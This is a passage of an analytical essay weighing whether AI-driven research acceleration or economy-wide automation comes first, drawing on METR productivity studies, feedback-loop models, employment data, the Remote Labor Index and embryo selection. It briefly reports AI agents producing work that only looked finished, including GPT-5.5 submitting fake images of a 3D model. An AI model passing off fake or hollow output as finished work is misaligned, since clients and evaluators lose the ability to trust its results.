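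Anthropic has since reported a much larger increase, with engineers contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 and Claude writing more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's account of its October 2026 securities filing. Kwa's method works less well for an increase this large, because the cancellation happens only when code has increased about sevenfold or eightfold. For a 45-fold increase, the same equations imply that researchers are between 3.7 times as productive, at an elasticity of 0.5, and 12 times as productive, at an elasticity of 2. By Greenblatt's rule, research would be 2 to 4 times as fast.

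Even the low end of that range is above the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's estimates. METR measured an average over about a year, and better research takes time to show up in finished models, so the gap may narrow. But the most likely explanation for the gap is that much of the new code has little value.

### From slower programmers to faster ones

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure how long people take to finish real work. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was making them about 20% faster. METR also had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks alone. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, which suggests that the developers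 lost time correcting work that only looked finished.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that the raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and many developers were unwilling to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away for that reason, the measured speed-up will be too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long each task had taken. From talking to participants, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

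Because experiments were so difficult, METR surveyed technical workers instead. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, at the median, and about 3 times as fast. The speed figure is higher because people use AI to do low-value tasks quickly. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

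The estimate for March 2025 is a reason to doubt the others, because it covers a time around that of the experiment in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The respondents did different work from those developers, so both results could be right, but people have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before. In a May review, METR (2026) likewise argued that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

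The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is more believable than any estimate of its size. In 2025, developers agreed to work without AI even though they expected it to help them. A year later, so many refused that METR could no longer run the experiment properly, and people don't usually keep insisting on a tool that slows them down.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues by itself. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating even with human labour and computing power fixed. They multiplied three quantities:

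return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one. They put the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about seven points.

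With a return of one, research effort has to triple every time efficiency triples, or progress slows down. If people and chips stay the same, the extra effort has to come from better AI. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by seven points, so that gain must triple research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point must increase research effort by about 15% (closer to 17% if the gains compound point by point). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

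They then estimated what AI had achieved so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

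The 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, and Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4% a point. In addition, the survey asked about people's productivity, but research also needs chips, so under Greenblatt's rule even a fourfold gain for staff is only about 5% a point for research as a whole.

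The 15% is less secure than it looks, too, because it depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
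| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. If companies are putting in much more effort to get the same progress, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and it is mainly useful for showing which numbers are needed to answer the question.

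METR's finding that progress has doubled sounds as if it must mean the threshold is behind us, but a loop well below the threshold can also double the pace. At 9% a point against a threshold of 15%, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs. Each improvement then helps AI to find another one 60% as large, which leads to another 60% as large as that:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

Progress would eventually settle at about 2.5 times the rate that growth in staff and chips alone would produce, and then stop accelerating. A loop at half strength would double the rate. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is about what we'd expect if Cunningham and colleagues were right that self-improvement was not yet sustaining itself. But the loop's full effect takes time to build, so a near-doubling within about a year is mild evidence that the loop is stronger than they thought, if AI caused most of the speedup.

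The gain from each point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's code output allows a very rough estimate of how fast the gain might be rising. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. On dprkay's graph, Anthropic's index was rising by 29 points a year, or about 15 points in those six months. By Kwa's square-root rule, each point made researchers about 4% more productive. If code then rose to 45 times its old level in the next quarter, each point added about 12%, or 7% for research as a whole under Greenblatt's rule. These estimates depend on counting every line of code as equally useful, which is surely wrong, and the 45-fold figure may be based on a different way of counting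 code. The gains per point are still below 15%, but another increase like the last one would bring them close to it.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. AI helps most with the parts of model training that are easiest to check, and some of those have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on work that AI is worse at, such as designing new kinds of model. METR's measurements mostly cover well-specified tasks, so they would show the spurt but might miss the obstacle after it.

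An AI company could test the 15% condition much more directly by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others a slightly older one, with the same number of chips, and comparing their progress over several months. If the newer model scored five points higher, its teams would have to make about twice as much progress to meet the condition, a difference large enough to detect with a modest number of teams. But a company racing its competitors would have to withhold its best model from some of its researchers, just as METR had to ask developers to work without AI.

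## Whether faster AI research reaches jobs and output

An AI company could make its research several times faster while most other employers noticed little difference, because a model can get much better at improving AI algorithms without getting much better at the work a hotel, a hospital or a law firm pays for. Which singularity comes first depends heavily on how closely these two kinds of improvement are linked.

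### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. AI research can therefore keep accelerating even if broad capabilities rise slowly.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to them, and on whether that amount shrinks. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, but each doubling adds less and less to what AI can do for ordinary employers:

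| Year | Doublings of efficiency | Gain in broad capabilities from each doubling | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 4 | 5% | 22% |

Research moves four times as fast in the third year as in the first, but customers see nearly the same improvement every year. If each doubling had kept adding 20% to broad capabilities, they would have more than doubled in the third year.

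Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so existing methods might be enough to surpass human researchers at tuning algorithms, but they might not be enough for practical work that companies have little data about. The acceleration would probably extend to software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while messier work would improve slowly. AI's recent mathematical proofs fit this pattern.

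### Whether AI has to practise in the real economy

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* scenario, arguing that a data centre full of automated AI researchers might be unable to produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself against a set of tests would score higher and higher but might still fail at the work those tests were meant to measure.

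Reed observes that models get good at what they can practise. AI companies buy exercises for them, and Mechanize, which sells such exercises, says an engineer makes each one by spending a week on one failure in a leading model. Programming is unusually easy to practise because programs are text, so the internet holds a huge record of the work itself, while for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which Claude can discuss persuasively but doesn't play very well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

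Reed argues that faster learning wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some, and for many tasks there is none. Simulated practice wouldn't solve it either, because the machines couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task they didn't yet understand. Reed points out that the people who maintain a piece of software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test. He also argues, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows which of two products customers will prefer until they can choose between them.

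AI companies would therefore have to deploy their models across the economy and learn from the results. If so, slow adoption delays both superintelligence and its benefits. Reed admits that parts of the argument are guesses and that he would be glad if it were true.

The best reply is that progress on narrow tasks might help with other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise test scores could discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. An AI with that ability could learn accountancy in its first weeks at a firm, as a new employee does, without first practising it in the data centre.

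Reed anticipated this reply, and doubts that isolated researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This is the weakest part of his case. To measure how well a model learns, a company needs problems that are new to the model and have answers the company can check, but they don't have to be commercially useful. It could invent new games and programming languages, or keep old scientific data with known results out of the model's training and test it on those. Such tests wouldn't show what customers want, so an AI would still need some experience with customers, but perhaps much less than Reed supposes.

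Even if Reed is right about everything, AI has to reach many occupations but doesn't have to take most of the jobs in any of them. A model needs to practise at some insurers to learn insurance work. If AI worked in 1% of the offices in every occupation, it would gain a lot of experience while almost everyone stayed employed. Reed himself suggests that AI companies might enter industries one at a time and run their own firms. His argument therefore gives us good reason to doubt that superintelligence will appear inside a sealed laboratory, but much less reason to expect mass unemployment first.

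### How output pays for better AI

The economy also affects AI research, because revenue pays for chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and can do a professional's work. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner could spend the profit on more chips to run more copies of the AI and train better versions, which would earn even more.

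Better chip technology strengthens this loop. From 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, which is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. 80,000 Hours also reports that leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- or fourfold a year and their revenue four- or fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue typically grows closer to threefold a year, and note that investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

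This loop can run inside a few companies at first without changing the economy much, but not for long. Generative AI revenue is about $175 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029 and reach about $43 trillion in 2031, close to the $50 trillion the world's workers earn now. By the early 2030s, either revenue growth will have slowed sharply or AI will be doing a large part of the world's work.

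Politics could slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loops through chips are slower than software research but more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop would sustain an acceleration by itself:

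| Loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| AI improves software | about 50% |
| AI improves chip technology | about 65% |
| AI helps to produce more chips | about 80% |

These are judgements, not measurements. But only software can improve in months without new factories, so if they are roughly right, the view that superintelligence will outpace the economy depends mainly on the software loop, the least certain of the three.

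### Robots that build robots

Adding chips alone can grow the economy only up to a point. 80,000 Hours suggests that without robots, extra AI would eventually be worth less than the cost of the chips it ran on, perhaps because everyone would already have the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision.

Capable robots would be a third resource, alongside software and chips. Today, a company that doubles its machines but not its staff produces less than twice as much. If robots can do the staff's work, the company can double its output by doubling its robots along with its other machines. Suppose a group of robots and factories is worth $1 million and makes $400,000 worth of goods a year. If $50,000 replaces worn-out equipment and $50,000 goes to the owners, the other $300,000 can buy more robots and factories. The group then grows by 30% a year, the usual threshold for a growth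 explosion, even if the robots never improve. If the robots also do research, growth can accelerate.

80,000 Hours cites a similar result from Epoch AI, which found that in a standard model, output would grow by 30% a year if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000 each. The article estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Robots would take decades to match the world's workforce of several billion people at the lower rate and a few years at the higher one. The estimate covers only manufacturing. Nobody has yet built a robot that can do most physical jobs, and the converted factories would need more motors, batteries and chips than other factories now make.

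In the article's forecast, the chip and robot loops transform the economy over five to 20 years, compared with months for the software loop. If the software loop works, superintelligence could therefore arrive long before robots take most manual jobs. If the software loop fades, machines would become more capable and more numerous at the same time, and the economic singularity would be much more likely to come first.

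### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating production would raise growth dramatically but that automating research alone might not, because different things limit the two processes.

Once machines can do all the work of production, growth is limited mainly by how quickly they can make more machines. Natural resources would also slow growth, but only a little, because they earn less than 5% of income. In one version of the model, where technology improves by 1% a year and land earns 5% of income, growth is about 1.5% a year while production needs people and 20% a year once it doesn't.

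Research is different because ideas get harder to find. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated a return to research of about one-third, far below the level at which progress sustains itself. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run growth but doesn't bring it close to an explosion. Growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year with a return of one-third, and from 0.6% to 1.5% with a return of three-fifths. The higher return allows for the average researcher having become less able as more people entered the profession.

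A large temporary burst is still possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips was doubling about every ten months. If the burst produced machines that could do every job, production would be automated too, and fast growth would continue.

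Some kinds of research have much higher returns. The number of people improving semiconductors grew only about a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a return of about five. However, the chip industry may have benefited from discoveries made elsewhere, in which case its own researchers contributed less than this estimate suggests.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a limit similar to Reed's. New technology may require information that people gain only by making and using things. If so, a million virtual Einsteins would soon run short of that information, and research could accelerate only as fast as the economy supplied more.

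If only research is automated, labour's share of income stays above zero, because people still have to make the goods. If machines take over production, that share usually falls towards zero, although total wages may rise or fall. Most people could therefore keep their jobs during fast growth that came from research alone, at least until the research produced robots good enough to do those jobs.

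### How a little automation elsewhere could tip the balance

Neither kind of automation has to be complete for growth to become explosive if the feedback loops reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector helps researchers in others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years.

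Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would only double growth.

A simplified calculation shows how such a low threshold is possible. Each loop's strength is the percentage by which a 1% increase in AI labour eventually raises AI labour through that loop. Growth becomes explosive if the strengths add up to more than one. The calculation assumes that the return to research is 1 for software, 5 for chips and one-third for everything else. It also assumes that labour earns two-thirds of income and that extra output pays for extra equipment.

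| Part of the economy | Strength if AI does all the work | If AI does 13% of all work | If AI does all software research and 5% of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Other research and ordinary production | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Total | 7.5 | 0.98 | 1.33 |

The returns to chip research and software research matter most here. When AI does 13% of everything, chips provide most of the strength because their past return to research is so high. Davidson and colleagues give chips even more relative weight, and find that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. When AI does all software research, software provides three-quarters of the strength. If the return to software research were 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, the total would be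 0.83 and growth wouldn't explode. With the other figures unchanged, that return has to be at least about 0.7 for growth to explode.

Growth in the model can therefore explode even when software research alone would fade. A return of 0.8 is too low for software to keep accelerating on fixed chips, but small contributions from chip research and the rest of the economy bring the total to 1.13. This result is the best reason to think that the software and economic loops, usually presented as rivals, might need each other.

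The weakest assumption is that plenty of AI labour can make up for the tasks AI can't do. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one for these results, whereas Jones and Tonetti, who emphasise weak links, use 0.3. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The 5% in the simulation is therefore hard to take literally, because if automation outside software stopped there, people would still do the other 95%, and with realistic bottlenecks their work would limit growth.

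Even without bottlenecks, output may take many decades to reach infinity if the loops are barely strong enough. The six years also start only once AI has fully automated software research, so they don't give a calendar date.

On the model's assumptions, the simulation ends in a growth explosion without an economic singularity. People still do 95% of the work outside software, and each task earns a fixed share of income. If labour started with two-thirds of all income, people would still earn about 63% of it, and wages would rise steeply along with output. People would lose their livelihoods only if automation went much further.

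### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed data on jobs come from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data to study firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how well language models could do the tasks involved, then compared employment across those occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

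| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25 in the three least exposed fifths | +10% |

There is no sign of widespread job loss, but employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has changed little.

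Some details suggest that AI is partly responsible. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. Employment fell among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, but rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice. This fits Reed's view that AI is weakest where nobody has written down how to do the work.

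Some of the gap may have other causes. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The firms in the sample are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, they report that the gap is smaller in national surveys, mainly because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors. They don't claim that AI caused the gap, and say that no single study can settle the question.

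SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so if hiring fell earlier, AI chatbots can't have started the decline.

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, that would be a long way from an economic singularity. Firms have become less willing to hire beginners for some kinds of office work, but they employ more people in total. The main danger is that the gap could grow, because experienced workers learned their skills in junior jobs. If firms stop offering those jobs, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire, which will give firms another reason to automate.

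### Productivity and the view from executives

AI has had little measurable effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If they are right, their firms would need about 0.6% fewer workers to produce that output.

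A gain of 1.4% in three years is less than half a percentage point a year. Executives may be underestimating AI, since for most of the past three years it couldn't complete long tasks unaided. But their expectations partly reflect their own plans, because they decide how quickly their firms adopt it.

Nordhaus used seven tests, including productivity growth, to conclude that no growth explosion is near. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 doesn't change that conclusion. They also cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found only modest productivity gains from language models.

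### Whether AI can do whole freelance projects

Employment and productivity figures reflect both what AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it. The Remote Labor Index measures only what AI can do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

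When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This more than sixfold improvement in about eight months, mostly in work other than programming, is the best evidence that narrow and broad capabilities are not completely separate.

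Better models account for only part of the improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the results, says that the new models also had stronger supporting software. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times its rivals' limit. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

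The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Dividing the spending limit by the success rate gives the most that each acceptable project could have cost:

| Model | Projects passed | Spending limit per project | Highest possible cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | about $930 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $790 |

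The true costs are lower if the agents often spent less than the limit. But at these success rates, a client who gave every project to AI might save nothing, even before paying someone to find the few good results. AI can't reliably check the results yet. 新智元 reports that automatic judges overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half and GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which the judges could detect only by opening the model. A client who knew which projects AI does well could save a great deal, so AI will probably take over particular kinds of freelance work long before it can do all of them.

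Much higher scores still wouldn't mean that AI could replace whole professions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects being scored are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with changes during the project. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from AI-related projects, but the finding fits an early stage in which AI changes freelance work without eliminating it.

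### Which order the evidence favours

AI research has sped up before the economy has. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while total employment was still rising and nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI on their firms. Erdil and Barnett's account suggests the opposite order, with the whole economy speeding up well before AI research does. So far, the evidence modestly favours the view that superintelligence comes first.

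A quiet labour market is only modest evidence for any one view, because several views predict it at this stage. Narayanan expects firms to take decades to reorganise, however good the models become. Chace now expects most people to keep their jobs until AI acquires common sense, and then to lose them very quickly. Trammell and Korinek note that a singularity led by research would give almost no warning in economic statistics, so calm data can't rule one out. Nor are calm data strong evidence for one, since they would look the same if AI research were about to slow down.

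The employment data also can't show whether the gap among young workers will spread to everyone else. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in a year, which might be the start of mass unemployment, or it might stop growing once firms have changed how they train beginners. A better early sign of mass unemployment would be a gap opening among experienced workers in exposed occupations too, because firms would then be replacing skills that people learn on the job.

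The Remote Labor Index could help distinguish between the views more quickly. If AI research keeps accelerating but scores on the index's projects level off, narrow capabilities are improving faster than broad ones, and Reed's argument becomes much stronger. If scores keep rising in fields where AI companies have few customers to learn from, AI probably doesn't need much real-world practice, and superintelligence could arrive while most firms are still deciding how to use the models they have.

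## How fast human abilities can be raised

Human enhancement could affect which singularity comes first. More capable workers might stay worth employing for longer, which would delay the economic singularity, and more capable AI researchers might build superintelligence sooner. Either effect requires a large gain in enough people before machines overtake them.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a simple form of genetic enhancement. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

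Brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do, so the choice is narrower than it sounds. If couples pair up at random, about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. If a score explains a share *R²* of the variation in IQ, the average gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is

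gain = 15 × √(*R²* / 2) × *m(n)*

where *m(n)* is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. It rises slowly. The eleventh embryo has only a one-in-eleven chance of beating the first ten, and when it does, it usually wins by a small margin.

| Embryos | *m(n)* | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if it explains 19% | Gain if it explains 50% |
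|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Doubling the gain from ten embryos would take nearly 600 of them, or a score that explains four times as much of the variation.

The formula accounts for most of the disagreement between published estimates. The best-known early estimate is from a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they calculated that the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points on average, assuming a spread of 7.5 points among the embryos. This corresponds to the last column of the table, which assumes a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, and no such score existed.

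In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated embryos by combining the DNA of real people. They selected among them using the polygenic scores of the time, which explained about 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The gain was about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from the five that a typical IVF cycle yields. Most of the gap between 11.5 and 2.5 points is therefore due to poor scores, and the rest is due to the smaller number of embryos.

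Scores have since improved. The American company Nucleus Genomics presented a new model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability in an evaluation using some 40,000 siblings. Nucleus projects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would gain half of that, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gain would be 5.4 points, roughly twice the 2019 estimate.

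Other estimates are lower. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* notes that published scores explain up to 11% of the variation among unrelated people, and its own results attribute about half of their predictive power to differences between families. For example, educated parents may pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books. Picking up the effect of the books helps a score predict differences between strangers, but it doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos, which would grow up in the same house. Selecting from ten embryos would gain 3.8 IQ points if the explained variation halves, or 2.7 if the correlation halves.

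The possible ceiling is also disputed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9 points for the best of ten, using common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, which by the formula corresponds to a score explaining 14% of the variance. Nucleus says it has already passed that. Such conflicts may arise because short intelligence tests are noisy, and researchers can either correct for the noise or leave it in. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, the correction raises the estimated gain by 29%. Outside researchers could narrow the dispute by running Nucleus's model on siblings whose abilities they had measured more thoroughly.

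Nobody has measured the intelligence of children born after this kind of selection, because the oldest are still too young. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. Radar Digital reports that in September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop some claims, having found no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. It was still offering predictions of intelligence in early December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

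Selecting embryos by genetic score can raise the average of a trait and still often be wrong about individuals. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families whose children had grown up, and found that in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height wasn't the tallest. For IQ, they considered choosing the best of ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation. A child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

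A small average gain has a larger effect at the high end of the IQ range, where many top researchers might come from. A gain of 5.4 points makes an IQ above 145 between two and three times as common among the selected children. But if parents used selection for one in every hundred babies, the number of such people in that generation would rise by only about 2%. These children would also need time to grow up, since one conceived in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052.

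AI can raise the gain by finding better scores, but it can't make the child grow up sooner.

### Editing embryos and shortening generations

Selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce, while editing could create new ones. *Embryo editing* calculates that the variant with the largest effect in a 2015 study was worth about half an IQ point, and notes that the gains from several edits can add up. At half a point each, 20 successful edits would give 10 points, though most variants have smaller effects. Geneticists would also need to know which variants affect intelligence. A variant can predict intelligence because people tend to inherit it together with another that affects it, and editing only the first would not raise intelligence.

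Safety has been the larger obstacle. Conventional CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, which can damage chromosomes. *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* (Moran) describes a method that makes precise changes in human embryos without that damage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that aims to repair single genes that cause disease and is testing its technology on cells in the laboratory. Raising intelligence would take many edits, each with a tiny benefit, so each would have to be far safer than an edit that prevented a fatal illness.

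Eggs and sperm made from other cells could have a much larger effect, by allowing a technique called iterated embryo selection. The 2016 blog post quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description:

1. A laboratory tests several embryos and selects the best.
2. It takes stem cells from them and turns these into eggs and sperm, which mature in six months or less.
3. It combines the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
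4. It repeats the process until the genetic changes are large.

If each round gained 7 points, five rounds would gain 35 points in about two and a half years instead of more than a century. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism forum, gives several standard deviations as the theoretical gain. The gain per round would probably shrink, since selection uses up genetic variation. The scores are also based on ordinary people, and nobody knows whether they would still be accurate for combinations of genes that no one has ever had. Shulman and Bostrom add that a laboratory would need to use many donors or remove harmful variants to avoid inbreeding. The children might then be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

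The second step doesn't yet work in humans. By 2016, scientists had turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups. In June 2026, Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing early eggs, but it has not yet grown the eggs to maturity. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes similar progress with sperm, which also haven't reached maturity. A different approach makes eggs from skin cells using the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep. Vazquez (2026) says in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* that these eggs can be fertilised, but calls the work preliminary.

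Deep learning models are already helping Conception compare its cells with those of real human ovaries. But even if the whole technique had worked perfectly in December 2026, five rounds would have lasted until mid-2029. The first children would have been born in 2030 and would turn 25 in 2055. Exceptional children might start research at 18, seven years earlier.

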